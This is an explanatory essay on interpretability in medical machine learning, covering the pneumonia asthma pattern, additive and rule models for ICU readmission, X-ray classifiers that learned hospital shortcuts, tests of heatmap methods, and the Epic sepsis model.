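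The decision meant using a less accurate model, which also sends some of the wrong people home. On the first data set, the network led by 0.09, a large margin. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later paper from the same group, calls it important to seek models with the highest possible predictive performance.

The team could also have tested the network without reading it, by switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for the test patients and seeing whether their scores fell. Caruana and colleagues report no such check, though it would be quick to run on each of the few dozen inputs. It would probably have exposed any fact that lowered the predicted risk for patients in general. It would be less reliable for facts whose effect depends on other facts, as in the two-drug network. Neural networks are used partly because they can pick up such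 combinations, so the team had some reason to distrust a quick check.

### A sum of curves

The 2015 model is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. Like a linear score, it adds up contributions from separate facts, but each contribution can follow a curve of any shape:

```
log(p / (1 - p)) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + f46(x46)
                     + ten terms of the form f(xi, xj)
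```

Here p is the patient's probability of dying, and x1 to x46 are the 46 facts in the data, such as age, temperature and asthma. The constant b sets the average risk. Each f is a function learned from the data, and its value is the number of points that the fact adds or subtracts. The points are in log-odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

Training first fits the 46 single curves, using many small decision trees that each look at one fact. It then searches the 1,035 possible pairs for those that best account for the remaining errors, and here it kept ten. Software draws each single term as a line graph, with the fact along the bottom and the points up the side, and each pair as a coloured grid. A pair term could represent the two-drug example exactly. The model cannot represent a pattern that requires three facts at once, and this restriction keeps it readable.

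For an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C, the calculation starts from a constant of −2.2, which corresponds to an average risk of about 10%. The patient's age adds 0.35 and the fever adds at least 1. If nothing else about the patient changes the score, the total is at least −0.85, which converts to a risk of death of about 30% or more. A doctor can see the reasons for this estimate in the graphs for age and temperature. The model calculates the risk from those same graphs, so they explain the estimate faithfully.

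The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients of a large hospital would be back within 30 days of discharge. That data set had 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 facts about each. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
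| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

This comparison does not include the 1990s neural network. With a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, it would score about 0.86, level with the GA2M.

The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will study them all, but the software can sort them by how many points they add for a single patient. One patient with a 93% predicted risk had been admitted 19 times in the previous year. Another with almost the same risk had received chemotherapy drugs, steroids and an anti-nausea drug, and the top six terms together more than quadrupled that patient's odds of readmission.

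### Finding and editing a bad curve

The GA2M, trained on the same patients, also learned the asthma pattern. Its graph for asthma shows a lower risk for people with the condition than for people without it. A doctor who sees this can delete the asthma term or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term doesn't change the average prediction, because training shifts every graph so that its values average zero over all patients.

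Suppose, for illustration, that asthma subtracts 0.3 points. The feverish 86-year-old would then have a predicted risk of 24% with asthma and 30% without. Deleting the asthma term would raise the risk with asthma to 30%, and changing it to plus 0.3 would raise it to 37%. The data include too few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment to show the right number, so the doctor has to supply it. The usual test won't confirm the correction either, because the test patients came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients did survive more often. A safer model may well get a slightly lower AUC.

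The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, lowered the predicted risk. The team had not noticed either effect in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. This is good evidence that the team was right to worry about what else the network might contain.

Another odd curve, the one for heart rate, showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data had no patients in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered both normal and missing heart rates as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first.

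### Four hours with 85 curves

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with doctors at the University Hospital Münster in Germany, in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They trained an additive model on 15,589 intensive-care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed its 85 terms in four hours, or about three minutes per term.

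They found problems with 33 terms and removed 18. Five of the 18 concerned a blood-clotting test that the hospital had changed in 2019, so a pattern learned from the older values would have misled doctors from then on. The physicians were the first to raise this, during the review. They also removed all five pairwise terms, because they could see what the grids showed but not what it meant for a patient. The removals did not reduce accuracy. The AUC was 0.681 with single curves only, 0.646 after the pairs were added, and 0.680 after the review.

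The reviewers found it hard to judge one measurement in isolation because they normally look at the whole patient. Most curves looked at least a little wrong to them, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have set a different threshold for which were acceptable. The reviewers also tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and were more inclined to trust the algorithm when they understood a curve less. People can read an additive model of this size, but they have to use judgement, which will sometimes be poor.

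### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin wants the choice made in the 1990s to become the norm for high-stakes decisions. Her objections to post-hoc explanations would be less persuasive if readable models were much less accurate, so she also gives a reason to expect that they usually aren't.

Many formulas will fit any finite data set almost equally well. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that perform within a chosen margin of the best one. If this set is large and its members make varied predictions, a simple formula can probably approximate at least one of them, which would give a model that is both simple and accurate. As evidence that such sets are often large, she points out that methods with quite different internal forms perform similarly.

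This is a plausibility argument, and Rudin presents it as a theory that still needs to be confirmed. It also depends on how much loss one tolerates. A model that is 0.05 worse than the best belongs to the set if the tolerated loss is 0.05, but not if it is 0.02. A formula can't determine how much loss is acceptable in an intensive-care unit.

Even when a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find. One approach is to search for the set of rules that minimizes

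```
share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules
```

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible set of rules would take far too long, so researchers have developed special search methods. Rudin accepts the extra work because an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a hospital or a court.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her favourite example is a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and her group won one of the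 prizes with an additive model.

### How large the accuracy gap is

Rudin limits her claim to data with meaningful columns. She agrees that the choice of method matters a great deal for images and sound. A model like the pneumonia one would be poorly suited to photographs because it would treat the brightness of each pixel as a separate fact with its own curve. The same shadow a centimetre lower would fall on different pixels, so the model would have to learn it again. Text has a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on those around it. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and identify the examples they used. She reports that these have come close to the accuracy of the ordinary networks they were built from, but they are much harder to read than a page of curves.

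For health records, the results depend heavily on which readable model is used. Logistic regression's AUC was 0.09 below the neural network's on the first pneumonia data set and 0.03 below that of boosted trees on readmission. Models that fit curves nearly closed the readmission gap, but nobody seems to have tried them on the first pneumonia data set. In Münster, the additive model's AUC of 0.680 was slightly above the 0.665 of boosted trees that used all 1,423 inputs. When Hegselmann and colleagues retrained both on records from a Boston hospital, the boosted trees scored higher, at 0.772 against 0.760. The Münster difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the Boston difference is about as large as that variation, so neither model was clearly better at either hospital.

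Rudin complains that when comparing models, researchers tune their own method carefully and the rival methods carelessly, which makes complex models look better than they are. The same habit can make readable models look better too. The Münster logistic regression reached only 0.587, below the 0.607 of a standard severity score, so logistic regression could probably have done better.

### Five rules for leaving intensive care

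A model far shorter than 67 curves is possible, at some cost. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, used 12,172 admissions to the intensive-care unit of Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They wanted to predict who would be back within seven days. With 550 facts per patient to choose from, the training procedure settled on five rules. This is the whole model:

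| Condition | Readmitted | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
| Longest clotting time at least 43.1, and average urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| Average white cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.8 | 16.2% | 464 |
| At least 6 potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
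| At least 2 platelet counts in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| None of these | 5.9% | 3,220 |

Older rule models usually put their rules in order. In *Falling Rule Lists* (2014), for example, a model of hospital readmission starts with the patients at highest risk, those with bed sores and a history of skipped appointments. Each later rule applies only to patients who match no earlier rule. Yang and colleagues show the drawback with a toy classifier whose first rule is "if it has feathers, it is a bird" and second is "if it has two legs, it is a chimpanzee". The second rule makes sense only if the reader remembers the first. Their own method, from *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), has no order. A patient who meets the conditions of two rules gets the readmission rate of everyone who meets either, and training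 favours rules whose overlapping groups have similar rates. A doctor can therefore read any rule by itself.

Two of the rules count tests and ignore their results. The Leiden team suggests that frequent potassium measurement may reflect an unstable patient or a worried doctor. A doctor reading the rules can see at once that the 13.1% partly reflects what colleagues thought on the first day. Deep Patient may have relied on the same kind of signal, but nobody could tell.

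The five rules had an AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.727 for a random forest and 0.752 for XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees. Given random pairs of one readmitted patient and one other patient, XGBoost ranks about five more pairs per hundred correctly than the rules do. The test set had only 2,435 patients and the 95% intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Yang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the data contain complex patterns that rules miss. Rule-based models can also be long. An older rule learner produced 846 rules on the same data and had an AUC of 0.647.

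Yang told Leiden Bio Science Park, in *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready to leave*, that the key question was whether the outcome was "logical and well-founded". Nobody has yet studied whether clinicians accept the model's rules or make better discharge decisions with them, and Yang and colleagues call such a study a necessary step before use. The newspaper Al-Ittihad nevertheless reported that the model had proved its effectiveness, which is more than the paper claims.

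### An opaque model as a drafting tool

A team can also train an opaque model, learn from it, and then use a simpler one. Yan (2026) did this with the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 3.85% had a fall or a related injury within a year. The transparent model was a Cox regression, a standard formula in which each fact multiplies a person's risk by a fixed factor. Its designer has to decide which facts to include, which have a nonlinear effect and which interact, which is hard to do by hand when there are hundreds of candidates.

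Yan trained a random survival forest, a random forest that predicts the time until an event, and used Shapley values, a feature attribution method, to see how the forest used each variable. From these results, a program suggested changes to the Cox model: dropping 15 of the 59 variables, adding nonlinear terms for age, frailty, body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation, and letting the effect of age vary with conditions such as stroke and osteoporosis.

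The C-index, a version of the AUC for the time until an event, rose from 0.715 to 0.719. The improvement is tiny, though the 95% interval for the difference (0.001 to 0.007) excludes zero. The method helped more when the team started from all 409 available facts. The C-index then rose from 0.713 to 0.722, the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129, and the predicted risks matched the observed ones better.

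*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) derives rules directly from an opaque model. Ten rules taken from a large collection of trees explained 31% of the variation in length of stay across 21,023 intensive-care admissions, compared with 21% for a single decision tree and 19% for a linear model.

Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations are partly wrong matters less here, because no doctor has to rely on the explanation when treating patients. If the Shapley values misdescribe the forest, they produce a poor suggestion, which the researchers can detect by testing the Cox model on new patients.

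### Where the reason for the asthma pattern came from

None of these models could have explained why asthma patients died less often, because the 46 facts in the pneumonia data describe patients as they arrived and don't record whether they went to intensive care. The GA2M showed that asthma was associated with fewer deaths, but the reason had to come from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma patients with pneumonia. A doctor without that knowledge might have concluded from the same graph that asthma drugs protect the lungs.

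Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as causal. Adding or removing a fact and retraining would change the other curves, because the model divides an effect among correlated facts. The age curve, for example, jumps at 67. They suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance, but they also list overfitting and the influence of other facts, measured or not, as possible reasons. Their explanation for chronic lung disease and chest pain is also a suspicion. Checking it would require data on how quickly those patients were treated and how many went to intensive care.

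## The X-ray model that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia data of the 1990s listed 46 named facts per patient, so a doctor could look at the curve for asthma and object to it. A chest X-ray has only pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on X-rays and found that the networks' scores depended partly on which hospital had taken the picture.

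The team used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and trained a network with about seven million parameters on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. No patient from these two hospitals supplied images for both training and testing, and the Indiana images served only as an external test. These are the AUCs:

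| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model that scored 0.931 scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, about the same as the models trained at each hospital alone. These lower scores are hard to reconcile with the seemingly excellent 0.931.

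### Why the hospital was worth knowing

The explanation is the difference in pneumonia rates, which were 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% in the NIH images. If the test images had these same rates, about 73% of the pairs that the pooled AUC compares consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A rule that uses only the hospital, scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gets all of those pairs right. In about another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of them right by chance. This adds up to an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

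A network could apply this rule only if it could identify the hospital from the pixels. A separate network trained to do so was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays from inpatient wards from those from the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could improve its predictions by detecting where an X-ray was taken.

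Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. It predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the condition being studied. Health records can contain similar traces of their source, as the Delphi-2M disease predictor shows.

One network's ability to identify the hospital doesn't prove that another network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. To test whether it did, the team built five data sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

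| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on pooled images from the two training hospitals, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether the unequal pneumonia rates also made the model worse at Indiana, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the AUCs of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the main experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC at Indiana. Pooling the data may well have improved the detector a little while greatly inflating its test result.

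The 34.2% figure partly reflects how Mount Sinai's images were labelled. A program processed the radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive if its report mentioned possible pneumonia. Most of the images were also portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

### How a heatmap is made

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. One way to make it uses the gradient. The software runs the X-ray through the network and gets a score, S. It then works backwards through the layers to compute, for every pixel, how fast S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

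```
G(i,j) = dS / dx(i,j)
```

x(i,j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. If G is 0.02 for a pixel, raising its brightness by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.002. One backward pass gives G for all 50,176 pixels, and the software usually colours each pixel by the absolute value of G.

The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a large white patch has already pushed the score close to its maximum, changing one pixel of the patch barely affects it, and the patch may stay dark on the map. Integrated gradients, a method designed to correct this, starts from a blank image, fades in the real one, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness.

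Class activation maps, which Zech and colleagues used, start near the other end of the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. By the last such layer, the image has become a stack of 7-by-7 grids, one for each learned pattern. The map for "this image is from the NIH" gives each of the 49 squares the value

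```
Y(i,j) = B0 + sum over k of B_k * X_k(i,j)
```

where X_k(i,j) is the response of pattern k in that square, B_k is the weight of that pattern in favour of the NIH, and B0 is a constant. The software then stretches the grid over the X-ray, so that each square covers 32 by 32 pixels. The network itself averages each grid before applying the weights, so the mean of the 49 values equals its score for the NIH. The map therefore divides up the score correctly, but the patterns have no names.

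Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks without such a simple last step. It replaces B_k with the average gradient of the score with respect to grid k, and it sets negative totals to zero.

### What the maps showed of the hospital

Zech and colleagues mapped which parts of 100 NIH images the network used to identify the hospital. On average, 35.7 of the 49 squares in an image were each enough for the network to predict with at least 95% certainty that the image came from the NIH, and every image had at least 21 such squares. The corners contributed most. On individual images, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right.

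The token was a useful discovery because anyone can see it and understand why it differs between hospitals. But covering it up would not have solved the problem, since most of the other squares also indicated which hospital the image came from. The maps do not show why. Zech and colleagues suspect differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their images, but could not determine which.

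A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not what it detected there. If a square over the lung lights up, the network may have responded to pneumonia or to traces of image compression, and the two maps could look identical. The team had to examine the images directly to learn why the emergency department was so easy to identify. Its scanners came from a different manufacturer, and the hospital had stored their images with black and white reversed. The published maps also come from the network trained to identify the hospital, so they don't show how much of any patient's pneumonia score came from the hospital.

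Removing shortcuts one by one may not work either. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a later study in which a model appeared to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that when they prevented the model from learning one shortcut, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

### COVID-19 detectors

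Many of the COVID-19 detectors that researchers announced in 2020 learned from data in which an image's source completely determined whether it was labelled as COVID-19, whereas at Mount Sinai and the NIH the hospital only changed the odds of pneumonia. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt detectors of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint of a paper published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021. Their COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the rest came from the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used.

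The models did well on new images from these two sources. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, they lost half their predictive performance. The Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from similar sources, so the team expected models trained on them to have fewer shortcuts available. But these models also did badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

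DeGrave and colleagues drew heatmaps with a variant of integrated gradients that compares each X-ray with many others instead of a blank image. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. To test whether the model relied on these features, the team edited the images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease (13.85 in log-odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it (5.63 in log-odds). Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

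These figures come from a few example images, so they show that the models could depend heavily on a marker, but not how much they did on average. A broader check also suggested that the models relied on such features. The team trained other networks to redraw healthy X-rays to resemble COVID-19 X-rays, and the reverse. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease, but they often changed the markers and borders too. The detectors reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite diagnosis from the originals.

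Testing at a new hospital would not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could detect a patient's sex from X-rays at both the original and new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both, a model could improve its predictions by using sex, without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues give an example that, like the asthma case, involves treatment. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it, so a model that detects tubes might do well at every hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

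In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the network's design had little effect, while better data made a large difference. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply images of patients both with and without the disease. How people assemble the data seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast alone were enough to predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

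### Heatmaps of a randomised network

Heatmaps can help find shortcuts only if they depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the parameters of a photograph classifier with random numbers. They started at the output layer, worked down to the input in 17 steps, and redrew the heatmaps after each one.

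Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps did not change. This method computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by those from Grad-CAM, failed too. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, and Adebayo and colleagues say both methods passed. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear, because one similarity measure grouped it with the two methods that failed.

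With integrated gradients, the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird stayed visible long afterwards. The method multiplies each gradient by the brightness of the pixel, so the original picture shows through even when the gradients are noise. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a map would presumably trace the ribs and the heart whatever the network had learned.

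In another check, the team trained networks on small pictures of digits and clothes after shuffling the labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, much as one would expect from a network that could classify it correctly.

Two replies limit these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it examined that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained on different objects with a random network. On these images even guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the object that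 determined the label. This is a fair criticism of the original test, since a photograph with one obvious object gives a map little else to highlight. However, a map can pass by changing with the parameters and still fail to show what drove the prediction.

### Tests on medical images in 2025 and 2026

No explanation method has done well in every recent test on medical images. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview, reports that on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM and similar methods often fail tests of whether their maps are reproducible and whether they respond to changes in the model's parameters. It also reports that physicians rated newer maps, based on a network's attention weights, more highly than Grad-CAM for collapsed lungs. These ratings measure how plausible a map looks, so they could favour one that hides the model's use of a shortcut.

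*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with outlines radiologists had drawn around 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford. The map's brightest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings when the model was the type of network Zech and DeGrave had used, and for 38.1% when it was a vision transformer, a newer design. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The first network's maps located enlarged hearts 96.4% of the time on NIH images, perhaps because the heart is large and always in roughly the same place.

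A miss is hard to interpret, though, because either the heatmap is wrong about the network or it correctly shows that the network relied on something outside the outline. If a model depends on a metal token, an accurate heatmap should highlight the token rather than the lung.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, distinguished between these possibilities by covering small patches of an X-ray and recording which ones changed the model's answer. They tested medical vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. A heatmap is faithful only if the model uses the image and the map highlights the patches that change the answer when covered. None of the vision-language models met both conditions. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same tests, which shows that the method can detect a faithful heatmap.

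Covering patches has its own problems, as the two-drug network showed for erasure in general. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a breast MRI classifier. It found that Grad-CAM and one attention-based method were consistently the strongest of those that explain a particular diagnosis, but which of the two did better depended on how the researchers set up the test.

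A developer can therefore use a heatmap as DeGrave and colleagues did, to get ideas to test by experiment. A doctor with one patient and one map can't run that experiment. In a later trial, heatmaps did not keep clinicians from being misled by faulty models. Lipton told Undark, in *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, that people look at the pretty pictures and end up "picking the one that looks like what they wanted to see".

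### An eye scan with a readable middle

Another option is to build the network so that it must produce something a doctor can check before it reaches a diagnosis. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, developed for Moorfields Eye Hospital in London with the AI company DeepMind. The system reads optical coherence tomography scans, which use reflected infrared light to make a three-dimensional picture of the retina.

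One network turns the scan into a tissue map that assigns every point to one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a type of damage or a flaw in the image. It learned from 877 scans, with the tissues outlined by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each. A separate network, which receives only this map, estimates the probability of several diseases and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. It learned from the maps of 14,884 scans.

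The team tested the system on 997 new patients, using their later records to establish the right referral. Its referral was wrong for 5.5% of them, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight specialists working from the scan alone. It never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral. When the specialists could also see the clinical notes and a photograph of the retina, five of them came close to the system's performance.

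De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, without the tissue map. Its error rate was the same, 5.5%, so in this case the readable step did not reduce accuracy, even though the data were images.

Unlike a heatmap, the tissue map is the second network's only input. If the map shows fluid under the retina, a doctor can check the scan to see whether the fluid is there. The system runs five versions of the first network, and their maps disagree where the scan is ambiguous, so the doctor can also see the ambiguity. The design blocks some shortcuts, because the look of a particular scanner can affect the referral only by changing the tissue map. The team retrained only the first network for a scanner from another manufacturer and reports that the referrals stayed as accurate on 116 patients.

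The second network is still opaque. A doctor can confirm that the fluid is real without learning why that amount in that place led to an urgent referral. The network could also still learn shortcuts from the map, for instance if one clinic's scans had more flaws and its patients were sicker. And the method needs experts who know in advance what to outline. Eye specialists could list the tissues and types of damage that matter for a referral, but nobody could have written such a list for Deep Patient's schizophrenia scores.

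## Sepsis alerts that give a score without a reason

An eye doctor at Moorfields can compare the tissue map with the scan. Staff at hundreds of American hospitals have had less information for checking software warnings of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 or 20 minutes, and sends an alert when the score reaches a cut-off chosen by the hospital. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want the alert to come before a doctor would notice the problem.

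Epic Systems makes both the model and the record software it runs in. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used that software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic told customers that the model's AUC was 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of the training data, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

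With the cut-off at 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It caught the other 843, or about one case for every eight patients it flagged. Healthcare Innovation reports one case for every 15 patients when counting a single alert per patient, which doesn't match these counts. If staff re-examined patients at every alert, they would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

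Of the 843, all but 183 received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours of it. By that measure, 38 patients were flagged for each one whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

Epic replied that the Michigan team had used a low cut-off, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher cut-off would have missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. The reduction may partly reflect other improvements hospitals make when they introduce a sepsis programme.

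Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted every case billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the company had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

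### A simple formula that outsiders could not read

In Burrell's terms, this first version was opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. The model was a penalized logistic regression, a weighted sum like the heart-risk score, fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Anyone with the list of weights could have worked out why one patient scored 12 and another 4.

Epic disputes that it kept clinicians uninformed about the score. Two of its staff write in Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that users can hover over the score to see which inputs it takes into account, and that organizations using Epic's software can obtain details of the model's development. This information is useful to customers, but Epic did not publish the formula for independent researchers to download and examine.

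The formula's secrecy mattered because its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a reader would have noticed a weight on them, much as readers noticed the asthma weight in the pneumonia model. Researchers could still study when the scores rose without seeing the formula.

In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) tested the model at five Colorado hospitals. The team, which included an Epic employee, found that the model predicted sepsis better than the hospitals' existing warning score (AUC 0.73 against 0.62). But the model's score reached the alert cut-off a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

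Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors already suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan and treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign of suspicion. The cut-off score was again 6.

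| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Part of the drop occurs because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, as one would expect if the model relied partly on what doctors had ordered.

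Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The timing of the model's scores supports this explanation. For Deep Patient it was only a possibility, because nobody had tested that system without its counts of test orders.

### A more accurate and less readable version

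In 2022 Epic released a second version, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It uses 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates. Epic has not published the trees, and a doctor could not follow them to a score even if it did. This version therefore combines the secrecy and complexity that separately made earlier models opaque.

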